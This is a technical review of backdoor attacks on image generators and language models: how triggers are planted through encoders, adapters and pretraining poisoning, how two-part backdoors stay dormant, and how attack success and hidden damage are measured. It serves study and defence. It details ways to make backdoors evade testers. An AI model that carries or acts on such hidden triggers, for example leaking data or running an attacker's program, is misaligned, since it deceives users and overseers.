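# Stealth and selective activation of backdoors in poisoned generative models

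## What a backdoor is and which parts of a generative model can carry one

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model to change its output when a chosen condition holds. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) built one into Stable Diffusion, a freely available system that draws pictures from written descriptions (prompts). Given an ordinary prompt about boats on a lake, the altered system drew that scene. When the researchers replaced a Latin o in the prompt with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, it drew the singer Rick Astley. A reader would see no difference between the prompts, but a computer stores the two letters under different codes, and the backdoor tied the Cyrillic code to a picture the attacker chose. One swapped letter was usually enough, though in some pictures traces of the original scene remained until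 the researchers swapped more.

The Cyrillic letter here is the trigger, the feature of an input that activates a backdoor. Words, emojis, topics and dates can also be triggers. A model is a poisoned model if someone changed its training data or its weights (the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model does) to plant a backdoor. Researchers compare it with the clean model, which is the same model without the change.

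*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) sets out two requirements for a backdoor in a GAN, an older type of image generator. The generator must produce the attacker's target on inputs with the trigger, and it must produce what a clean generator would on ordinary inputs. The second requirement, usually called normal functionality, makes a backdoor hard to detect from test scores. *BadNets* (2017) describes the same problem earlier in image classifiers that score as well as the best on their users' own test data. One of them, a classifier for American street signs, labels a stop sign as a speed limit when someone adds a special sticker.

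A backdoored model may not behave quite normally without the trigger, though. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated the Stable Diffusion attack with black-and-white photography as the attacker's target style, then tested prompts without the trigger. When asked for a black and white photo of a cat, the model produced one in colour. The damage was concentrated in prompts related to the target style, so it would barely affect an average over a general test set.

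### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and malware

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can produce the same harmful output as a backdoor, but they also work on a clean model. A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits a weakness nobody planted to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page.

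A backdoor differs from a prompt injection in when the malicious rule arrives. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that in a prompt injection, the attacker supplies the rule at run time, and it normally disappears with the conversation. A backdoor is already in the model, and the trigger only activates it, so the same trigger may do nothing to a clean model. A presentation by Vassilev for the US standards agency NIST similarly separates poisoning at training time from manipulation of the model's answers at the time of use.

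A learned backdoor is different from ordinary malware in a model file. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, allow program code to run while the model is being loaded. Conventional security tools can look for such code, but this doesn't reveal a learned backdoor because the backdoor consists only of slightly different numbers among the millions or billions in the model.

A backdoor also differs from a constant bias. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place basic backdoors in the middle of a range, above systematic political slant and below what they call secret loyalties. Standard evaluations find political slant fairly easily because it needs no trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would work for the attacker across many situations, also without a trigger.

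### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a chain of parts, and the altered system in the opening example had only one altered part. The first part is the text encoder. It cuts the prompt into tokens (short pieces of text) and turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for the prompt's meaning. The second part, the denoiser, starts from random noise in a compressed version of image space and removes the noise little by little, and the embeddings steer it at each step. In older systems the denoiser is a type of network called a U-Net; newer ones such as Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Last comes the image decoder, which expands the compressed result into pixels. With E for the encoder, G for the denoiser and D for the decoder, the whole chain is

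picture = D( G( noise, E(prompt) ) )

Struppek and his colleagues modified only the encoder, E. They froze one copy of it and trained another to match the frozen copy's embeddings on prompts without the trigger. For a prompt with the trigger, the trained copy should instead produce the embedding that the frozen copy gives for the attacker's description. The clean denoiser then receives an ordinary embedding of the wrong description and generates an image of it. The denoiser and decoder are unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

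An attacker who controls only the encoder can choose what the denoiser generates but cannot make it reproduce a particular stored image, as Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*. To make it reproduce that image, the attacker has to alter the denoiser too.

Newer systems have more encoders, and the denoiser combines their outputs. FLUX has two, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the look-alike letter on Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the number of encoders an attacker must poison depends on how much the attacker wants to change. Poisoning one encoder was enough to replace a dog with another object, but replacing the whole scene worked reliably only when all three were poisoned.

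### Language models, adapters and agents

A language model has fewer visibly separate parts. It reads text and produces more, one token at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on a smaller, selected set so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Users who want a more specialised model often add an adapter (typically a LoRA), a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour and can be shared as a separate file. Chen and colleagues also planted their image backdoors through adapters with fewer than 0.2% as many weights as the encoders, and this worked about as well as retraining the encoders in full.

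When a language model runs as an agent, ordinary software called the harness assembles its prompts, keeps a memory between sessions, holds passwords, offers tools such as email or a command line, and carries out the commands the model writes. The harness gives an attacker more places to hide a conditional instruction, including a stored memory, a tool description, a start-up file, and the template that formats chat messages and is distributed with the model's weights. Matsuoka reserves the term "weight backdoor" for rules in the weights and treats instructions hidden elsewhere as implants in the surrounding system.

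The location of a backdoor determines what has to be replaced to remove it. Poisoned weights require a new model, while a poisoned memory has to be wiped, and neither repair fixes the other problem. The harness also limits how much harm a backdoor can do. A model that can only chat can at worst write something harmful, while the same backdoor in an agent with a command line could delete files.

### Why people build from strangers' parts

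Rawat and colleagues expected companies to get trained models from third parties if they lacked the hardware, data and expertise to train their own. They cite up to 40 days of GPU time for training StyleGAN, an older model that generates realistic faces.

The other reason is convenience. The parts of an image generator connect in a standard way, so a developer can combine a text encoder that somebody has tuned for anime vocabulary with a denoiser that somebody else has tuned for a particular visual style, and have a customised system without training anything. Jiang and colleagues describe developers doing this with parts downloaded from public platforms such as Hugging Face. People also tend to use a downloaded encoder as it is, so the attacker need not worry that further training will remove the backdoor.

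A poisoned part can also work in systems its maker didn't plan for. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors, made for an image generator, into an image search engine without changing it. Prompts containing the triggers returned images close to the attacker's descriptions.

### The condition that switches a backdoor on

All of these cases fit one formula, which Matsuoka states for agents. Let a be the system's output or action, x the current input, e the surroundings (such as retrieved documents), m the memory, and h the state of the harness. T is a test on these four things that comes out as either 1 or 0. The system then chooses its output with probability

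p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

where p_mal is the attacker's policy and p_benign the ordinary one. The attacker wants the first line to work reliably, the second to look like a clean model, and T to equal 1 very rarely by accident.

T can depend on both the input and the state of the system. In the simplest case, T = F × S, where F is 1 when the input has the right feature and S is 1 when the system is in the right state. For an image pipeline, that state includes the other parts of the pipeline.

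F makes activation selective, so the backdoor responds to the chosen inputs and to few or no others. The Cyrillic letter is an example of selective activation alone, since the poisoned encoder only needed the rest of the system to be a normal Stable Diffusion. S makes the backdoor dormant, so even an input with the correct trigger produces nothing unusual until some further condition is met. Jiang and colleagues built a dormant backdoor with one half in the encoder and the other in the denoiser, and designed each half to stay inactive when paired with a clean version of the other component.

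Selective activation makes a backdoor hard to find, but a tester with the whole system could in principle find the input that triggers it. If the backdoor is dormant, a tester who examines one component alone will see only clean behaviour, even after trying every possible input, including the correct trigger, because S is 0 throughout.

The split between input and surroundings is less clear for agents. A web page that an agent fetches is part of the surroundings e in Matsuoka's notation, but it reaches the model as text, much as a prompt does. For most purposes it makes sense to count the page as input, since an attacker can put a trigger in it.

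### How the poison gets in

An attacker can alter the training data, the weights directly, or a component that other people will download. Attackers usually do the last two together. Struppek and colleagues planted a single backdoor in a trained encoder with under two minutes of computing, and they suggest that an attacker could then distribute the altered encoder from a web address that closely resembles the genuine one.

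An attacker can poison training data without access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne rank this kind of poisoning, whether at pretraining or post-training, as the main threat to the most advanced models. For a long time, the amount of poisoned data required seemed to be an obstacle, because earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

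In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish, and the backdoor counted as successful if the trained model also produced gibberish after the trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

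Could an outsider get 250 documents into a training set? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that developers use to remove bad data. Multiplied together, that is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated posting could manage that. I would not lean hard on the result, however, because

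 the two numbers do not quite fit together. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Graf and her colleagues also found that gibberish of this kind does not survive when a developer has a language model rewrite web text before training, though about two-thirds of the planted claims in plain prose did.

The figure of 250 has limits, because gibberish is simple to teach and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case. They poisoned only the pretraining data, put the models through a full and clean post-training into command-line agents, and checked whether the trigger still made an agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 2,500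 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters issued such a command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts, in a single training run. These documents were short, so together they held only slightly more text than the 250 had. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, roughly half a million documents, the rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters and 92.7% when it was an ordinary-looking file path.

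Researchers have not settled whether larger models are easier or harder to poison in this way. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse after post-training. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one roughly ten times its size kept under 15%. But their poison had no trigger and only nudged the model to prefer one company over another, so the two results may not conflict. Both groups trained models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

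## How attack success, normal behaviour and dormancy are measured

Most of the percentages in backdoor experiments are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's chosen output appears, or, in the form that *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives,

attack success rate = successful triggered outputs / all triggered inputs × 100%

Researchers using the formula still have to decide how many attempts to give each input, what to compare the result with, and who or what judges the outputs.

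### Attempts and baselines

The number of attempts matters because a generative model can give different answers to the same input. If an output appears on a single attempt with probability p, it appears at least once in K attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 32 attempts and 98% in 392. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison of two jailbreaks in which one scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and the other scored 31% with a single attempt. Because the number of attempts differed, the scores give little evidence about which method is better. Backdoor studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Hu and colleagues measured 1.4% for their poisoned agent with 32 attempts per prompt, and the figure would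 have been lower with one.

A success rate also needs a baseline. When attackers want a model to answer requests that it would otherwise refuse, researchers count any response other than a refusal as a success. But models sometimes answer such requests without an attack, and some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and her colleagues looked through one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts in that set succeeded on the first attempt with no jailbreak. One remedy is to report the poisoned model's success rates with and without the trigger, as the language-model benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) does.

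This doesn't rule out that the trigger would have the same effect on a clean model. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied language backdoors whose trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. Rewriting a sentence can change a model's answer even if nobody has poisoned the model, and they found that the backdoor was not the main reason for the very high success rates of these attacks. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate:

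success rate difference = success rate of the poisoned model − success rate of the clean model

The correction makes no difference for the look-alike letter in image generators, because Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% for the clean model on all four kinds of target they tried (a whole scene, an object, a style and an action).

### Who decides that an attack worked

Measuring attack success can require judging whether a picture is in a particular style, such as Van Gogh's. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier for this on pictures that a clean Stable Diffusion model generated from ordinary captions, with and without the style added to the prompt. The classifier distinguished the two groups with over 98% accuracy. Chen and colleagues used similar classifiers for styles and objects. For scenes and actions, they used a visual question-answering model with a yes-or-no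 question, such as whether the people are touching the animal. Their backdoors reached 100% success on styles and 77% on actions, but some of that gap may come from the different measurement methods.

Human ratings are an expensive alternative to automatic scores. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports both, with human ratings of 100 images per model. Only one person rated each image, so we can't know how often two raters would have disagreed.

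Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make two measured success rates comparable. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors.

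The formula makes dormancy especially hard to measure. If a backdoor is perfectly dormant, α is 0 and the measured rate equals FPR. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of pictures will therefore give a dormant backdoor a success rate of 2%, and a backdoor that activates on 0.5% of pictures will look almost the same. A researcher who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct for them, but they must be measured on pictures from the system under test, whereas the 98% for the Van Gogh classifier came from pictures by a clean model.

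All of these judges are also told what to look for. *BlackMirror* (2026), which proposes a detector for image backdoors, uses a vision-language model to check every triggered image for the attacker's intended effect. The detector doesn't get this information. An auditor wouldn't have it in practice either, and nobody can compute an attack success rate without knowing the trigger and the target.

### False activations

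The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the attacker's output appears. It measures how selective a backdoor is and depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the researcher picks.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent leak data when certain words occur in a query. Its test used 5,000 general-purpose queries. With a one-word trigger, the backdoor activated by mistake on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, depending on the model. Two-word triggers reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%, and five-word triggers to 0.1%, or about five queries. A tester could easily miss so few, but a service that handles a million such queries a day would see about a thousand false activations.

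General queries rarely come close to the trigger, so they reveal little about how precisely the backdoor responds. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a meaning as the trigger instead of a particular word. It measures attack success on 100 rewordings that the model did not see in training, and false activation on prompts that contain only part of the meaning. Souly and colleagues ran a similar check on language models, which they call near-trigger accuracy, and it remained high along with accuracy on ordinary inputs. Neither kind of test can easily replace the other, because general queries give the rate of false activation that users would experience, while near misses show whether a tester who guesses almost the right trigger would notice anything.

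### Scores for pictures

If the attacker wants one particular stored picture, researchers can compare it directly with the generated one. Jiang and colleagues use the structural similarity index, SSIM. For two pictures x and y it is

SSIM = (2 μx μy + c1)(2 σxy + c2) / ((μx² + μy² + c1)(σx² + σy² + c2))

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance in brightness, σxy the covariance between the pictures, and c1 and c2 small constants that prevent division by zero. Software computes this over small windows and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. SSIM is no use for targets such as "a cat", because two good pictures of a cat can differ at almost every point. An average SSIM is also not a success rate. A value of 0.5 could mean that every picture half resembles the target, or that some are copies and the others are unrelated.

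For normal functionality, most image studies report the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network first turns every picture into a list of numbers. With μr and Σr for the mean and covariance of these lists over the real pictures, and μg and Σg for the generated ones,

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½ )

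where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. The prompts don't appear anywhere in this formula, so a model that drew excellent pictures of the wrong things could still score well. FID isn't a plain measure of quality either. Chen and colleagues measured 24.46 for a clean Stable Diffusion 3 and 19.7 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the first is the newer and more capable system. One of their poisoned versions of Stable Diffusion 3 scored 24.29, a little better than the clean model, so differences of that size reveal nothing about damage.

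The CLIP score covers what FID leaves out, the fit between picture and prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into embeddings in the same space. For a picture I and a text T,

CLIP score = max( 100 × cos(E(I), E(T)), 0 )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Researchers use it in two ways. The score against the original prompt on ordinary inputs measures normal functionality, and the score against the attacker's target on triggered inputs measures success. It can miss errors of composition, such as which object is on top of which. Absolute values also don't carry over from one study to another. Jiang and colleagues give 26.85 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Chen and colleagues 15.20 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is a close relative. There is a further trap, because the text encoder in many image generators is itself a CLIP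 encoder. The evaluator has to be a separate clean copy, or a poisoned encoder would end up grading its own work.

A fourth measure, LPIPS, is the perceptual distance between two individual images. Researchers use it to compare the images that the clean and poisoned models generate from the same prompt. It can reveal changes that don't affect FID, since a model can generate an entirely different image of the same quality.

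### Benchmarks and perplexity for language models

For language models, the usual measure of normal functionality is clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Studies of chat models and agents often use a general benchmark score instead. The data-leaking agents, for example, lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. For tasks with reference answers, such as translation or summarising, researchers can also measure how much wording the output shares with the reference. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) lists several such scores. An unchanged benchmark score is good evidence that the model has kept its general abilities, but, as with the street-sign classifier, it can't rule out a backdoor.

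Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens w1 to wN,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wi | w1, …, wi−1) )

Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a language model, so odd text scores higher than fluent text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes input filters that use it to remove words that make a prompt much less predictable. Attackers can use the same score to choose a trigger that the filter will let through, such as an ordinary word or familiar phrase, which hardly raises perplexity. Checking the perplexity of outputs would reveal a backdoor that produces gibberish, but not one that produces fluent but false statements or well-formed commands.

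*ELBA-Bench* (2025) argues that benchmarks for backdoors in language models concentrate on attack success and neglect clean performance and stealth. A high success rate does not show that a backdoor is hidden, because the model may also misbehave so often that its users would notice.

### What BackdoorDM standardises

Researchers who attack image generators have mostly chosen their own targets, prompts and judges. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) runs nine attacks and four defences under one set of definitions. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be a fixed picture, a patch in one corner, an extra object, a replaced object or a new style. It also writes the different training methods as special cases of one formula, with separate terms for triggers in the text, for triggers in the starting noise (the only place for one in a generator that takes no prompt) and for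 keeping the model close to the clean one on ordinary inputs.

The measures fall into three groups. Specificity covers what happens with the trigger, utility covers what happens without it, and efficiency covers the computing time and data the attack needs. Specificity includes the preservation rate, which most earlier work did not measure. If the attacker wants to replace a dog with a cat, everything else in the prompt should still appear, or the user will notice that something is wrong. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, to list the objects and details in the prompt other than the target, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and answer the questions from the picture. The preservation rate is the percentage of yes answers. They also use GPT-4o to judge attack success, with a similar question about the target.

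The table gives results for replacing a dog with a cat in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first row is the encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues. BadT2I trains the generator on poisoned pairs of pictures and captions, and EvilEdit changes weights directly without training data. The two versions of PaaS rely on methods people normally use to teach a generator a new subject from a few photos. One, textual inversion, adds the embedding of a new word, and the other, DreamBooth, changes the model's weights. ViT is an older image classifier with a fixed list of labels.

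| Attack | Success, ViT as judge | Success, GPT-4o as judge | Rest of prompt preserved | LPIPS on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 0.17 |
| PaaS, textual inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 0.006 |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 0.59 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 0.18 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 0.21 |

EvilEdit's success rate is 24 percentage points higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with a ViT classifier, which puts it ahead of DreamBooth. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's labels, which are often finer or coarser than the attacker's target. The attack with the highest success rate, a version of the encoder attack, also loses nearly everything else in the prompt. This is expected because it replaces the triggered prompt with a fixed description, but the success rate alone would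 make it look like the best attack by far.

The last column shows the weakness of FID. Textual inversion and BadT2I have nearly the same FID (18.4 and 18.0), but by LPIPS, textual inversion leaves ordinary pictures almost unchanged while BadT2I alters them a good deal.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used and how the images were judged. Chen and colleagues also ran EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an object as the target, and they report a success rate of 100%. They used short prompts about a single object in a simple scene and a classifier trained for that target, while Lin and colleagues used captions from a general collection of photos. Another attack in BackdoorDM, which puts a patch in the corner of the picture, had a success rate of only 34.1%. Lin and colleagues suspect that its original test overstated its success because every prompt was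 "a photo of a" plus one word.

BackdoorDM covers only image generators. It does not measure dormancy, because it treats each model as either clean or poisoned.

### The grid for a two-part backdoor

Dormancy depends on how components combine, so testing it takes more runs. If a backdoor is split between the text encoder and the denoiser, each component can be clean or poisoned, which gives four pipelines. Each pipeline has to run with and without the trigger.

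| Text encoder | Denoiser | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | baseline for ordinary output | baseline for the trigger's own effect |
| poisoned | clean | normal functionality | dormancy |
| clean | poisoned | normal functionality | dormancy |
| poisoned | poisoned | normal functionality and false activations | attack success |

The attacker wants the target output to appear only when the poisoned model receives a prompt containing the trigger. Evaluators also need to run the same prompt through a clean model, a step that is easy to forget, to tell whether a change in the picture comes from a backdoor or just from adding an odd character or extra word to the prompt.

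Jiang and colleagues ran most of this grid, though they give a triggered score for only one of the two mixed pipelines and show sample pictures for the other. They measure dormancy with the same scores as attack success, so they count a backdoor as dormant if the triggered picture doesn't resemble the attacker's target. This test is weak because the trigger could make a mixed pipeline produce a garbled picture, which wouldn't resemble the target either. That is a real possibility in their design, since the poisoned encoder outputs an altered embedding for a triggered prompt whichever denoiser follows it. A stricter test would compare the mixed pipeline's picture with a clean pipeline's picture from the same triggered prompt and starting noise, using a measure such as LPIPS.

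The grid also needs a control that pairs a poisoned part with an unrelated one, such as a denoiser tuned for anime or one carrying a completely different backdoor. The eight cells show only that the poisoned encoder does nothing with the original clean denoiser. If it also activates with an unrelated denoiser, the second condition is much looser than the attacker intended, and the backdoor could be discovered in systems where it was supposed to stay hidden. Jiang and colleagues tested their attack on nine combinations of customised encoders and denoisers, but both parts carried matching halves of the backdoor in those runs. The results show that the backdoor works across different base models, but they don't show whether it stays dormant when the parts don't match.

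Each additional component doubles the number of cells. A system with n components has 2^n combinations of clean and poisoned parts, each tested with and without the trigger, so Stable Diffusion 3, with three text encoders, needs 16 cells for the encoders alone, and HiDream-I1, with four, needs 32. Chen and colleagues tested all seven combinations in which at least one encoder of Stable Diffusion 3 is poisoned. Some gave intermediate results. For example, the attack replaced a whole scene 70% of the time with two poisoned encoders, compared with 98% with three. Dormancy can therefore be a matter of degree, and a study should report it as a rate. The reliability of that rate depends on the sample, and Chen and colleagues used 50 captions to test scenes and styles, compared with 10,000 for FID.

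### Damage that averages hide

Researchers usually measure behaviour without the trigger using FID and CLIP scores over thousands of general captions. These scores barely reflect the kind of damage that Chen and Zhu found near the attacker's target. Chen and Zhu tested 120 prompts that combined 20 everyday subjects with six ways of asking for a black and white picture, including the black and white cat that came out in colour. A further 120 prompts, used as controls, paired the same subjects with neutral terms such as "photo" or "close-up photo". None of the 240 prompts contained the trigger.

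Chen and Zhu call their method SEMAD, for Semantic Alignment and Drift, and it has two measures. The first looks only at the text encoder. With f_clean(x) and f_bd(x) for the embeddings of a prompt x from the clean and the poisoned encoder, the semantic drift score is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos( f_clean(x), f_bd(x) )

The score is 0 if both embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. For the backdoor targeting black-and-white photography, the mean drift of the related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor targeting a blurry style and 1.50 for one targeting a dog, which was tested on puppies and various breeds. Some related prompts drifted much further than the mean.

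Drift in the embedding need not show in the picture, so the second measure compares the pictures. Both models draw the same prompt from the same random seed, and a separate clean CLIP model scores each result:

Δs(x) = s(x, picture from poisoned model) − s(x, picture from clean model)

Δs stayed close to 0 on the control prompts but was clearly lower on the black-and-white prompts (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). On the worst-affected prompts it fell to −0.10, a loss of about a third.

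The difference for the dog was not significant (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). The evidence is thin for Chen and Zhu's point that the worst-hit dog prompts still lost more than the worst-hit controls. At the 5% mark, the dog prompts lost 0.026 and the controls 0.023, and at the 1% mark the controls did slightly worse. For objects, the study shows a modest drift in the encoder and little sign of harm to the pictures.

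Earlier tests missed the damage to styles because few of their prompts asked for the affected style. If one caption in a hundred in a general test set asks for a black and white picture, and each of those pictures scores 0.10 lower, the average falls by only 0.001, which nobody would notice. Chen and Zhu describe general test sets as sparse sampling and their own prompts as dense sampling around the target. Sparse sampling explains how Struppek and colleagues could report only a small drop, from about 0.30 to 0.28, for an attack that badly damages one style.

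Their explanation of the damage itself is that the attacker's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target while it holds ordinary prompts in place. The target itself hardly moves, but the prompts around it do. If Δf(x) is the difference between the two embeddings of x, then for a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x0,

Δf(x0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x0) + J δ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the drift changes as one moves away from the target. Chen and Zhu measured this on small groups of similar prompts. Around the black-and-white prompts, small changes of wording altered the drift more than they did around the controls, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. They suggest that a style is fragile because it corresponds to the same direction for many different subjects, so a shift along that direction affects all of them. A dog occupies a smaller and more compact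 region.

Other attacks had a similar effect. Nightshade, which poisons an image generator's training data, degraded the results for prompts about cats when cats were the target. In an image encoder with a backdoor aimed at lorikeets, pictures of other birds drifted more than unrelated pictures, and slightly more than the lorikeets. Textual inversion was the exception. It does not change the encoder's weights, and the black-and-white prompts did about as well as the controls, consistent with its very low LPIPS in BackdoorDM. The damage seems to come from retraining the encoder, though Chen and Zhu did not test backdoors in the denoiser.

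Chen and Zhu retrained a clean encoder on ordinary captions as a harmless reference, but they tested it on general prompts and not on black-and-white ones. Harmless retraining might also damage some styles, so it is unclear from their results how much of the damage is specific to backdoors.

Some defences edit the model so that it treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this would leave the embeddings of all other prompts unchanged, so the attack success rate could fall to zero while the damage remained. They infer this from how the defences work and did not measure it.

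To use the drift score, an auditor would need the clean encoder, because f_clean is part of the formula, and prompts near a target that only the attacker knows. Not knowing the target may be the smaller problem. The score does not require generating images, so an auditor could test thousands of styles and objects with little compute and look for a region that has moved more than the others. But an encoder legitimately tuned for anime will also have moved, probably most around the words it was tuned for.

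## Experiments that poison only some parts of a generation pipeline

The effect of a backdoor in one part of a pipeline depends on how the other parts respond to that part's output. Struppek and colleagues altered an encoder so that it gives the denoiser an ordinary embedding of the wrong description, and any compatible denoiser will draw that description. Jiang and colleagues instead built a backdoor in two parts. Their poisoned encoder produces an embedding that should have no special effect on a clean denoiser, and the attacker's picture appears only if the denoiser is also poisoned.

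### A signal between two poisoned parts

The two halves of the CBACT2I attack share a mark that the attacker places in a prompt's embedding. In Stable Diffusion, this embedding is a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each token. The mark overwrites only one vector, so the embedding keeps most of the prompt's description.

Jiang and colleagues trained the encoder much as Struppek and colleagues did, to match a clean encoder on ordinary prompts. For prompts with the trigger, they trained it to produce the embedding of the same prompt without the trigger, plus the mark. They separately trained a copy of the denoiser to generate the attacker's stored picture or apply the attacker's style when the embedding has the mark, and to behave like the clean denoiser otherwise.

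The two halves are trained independently, so an attacker can make them at the same time or months apart. On the same hardware, training both halves took 63 minutes, while an attack that trains the whole pipeline at once took 176.

Suppose a user asks for a teddy bear sitting on a small white toilet (one of the captions in the tests), and the prompt contains the trigger. Let x be the prompt without the trigger and x* the prompt with it. E and G are the clean encoder and denoiser, E′ and G′ the poisoned ones, and m(e) is an embedding e with the mark added. If the training works perfectly, E′(x*) = m(E(x)), and the four pairings compute

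clean encoder, clean denoiser: G( E(x*) )

poisoned encoder, clean denoiser: G( m(E(x)) )

clean encoder, poisoned denoiser: G′( E(x*) )

poisoned encoder, poisoned denoiser: G′( m(E(x)) )

When both the encoder and the denoiser are clean, the user gets a teddy bear, perhaps a slightly odd one because of the strange letter or extra word in the prompt. When only the denoiser is poisoned, the embedding has no mark, so G′ behaves like G and also draws the bear. When only the encoder is poisoned, the embedding has the mark, but the clean denoiser never learned to associate it with anything, and most of the embedding still describes a bear on a toilet. The attacker's picture appears only when both parts are poisoned, because the embedding then has the mark and the denoiser responds to it.

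Poisoning only the denoiser is safer for the attacker than poisoning only the encoder. A clean encoder isn't trained to produce the mark, and the poisoned denoiser was trained to imitate a clean one on that encoder's embeddings, so dormancy follows almost directly from the training. Nothing in the training ensures dormancy when only the encoder is poisoned. The clean denoiser receives an embedding unlike any it was trained on, and whether it still draws a normal bear depends on how much it relies on the overwritten vector, which can only be determined by measurement.

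### The missing number

The table gives the results when the trigger is a look-alike letter and the target a stored cartoon.

| Text encoder | Denoiser | FID without the trigger | CLIP score without the trigger | SSIM to the target with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 17.12 | 26.85 | not given |
| poisoned | clean | 17.44 | 26.52 | not given |
| clean | poisoned | 17.51 | 26.64 | 0.11 |
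| poisoned | poisoned | 17.77 | 26.24 | 0.94 |

On ordinary prompts, the four pipelines are nearly the same by these measures. With the trigger, the fully poisoned pipeline reproduces the cartoon closely, but the pipeline with only a poisoned denoiser does not. When the target was Van Gogh's style instead of a stored picture, the fully poisoned pipeline succeeded on about 94% of triggered prompts.

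The table gives no dormancy figure for the pipeline with only the encoder poisoned, the one where dormancy was in doubt. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues state that this pairing leads to the same conclusions as the other, but they give no numbers there either. The claim is plausible because the mark changes so little of the embedding, but only a handful of pictures support it.

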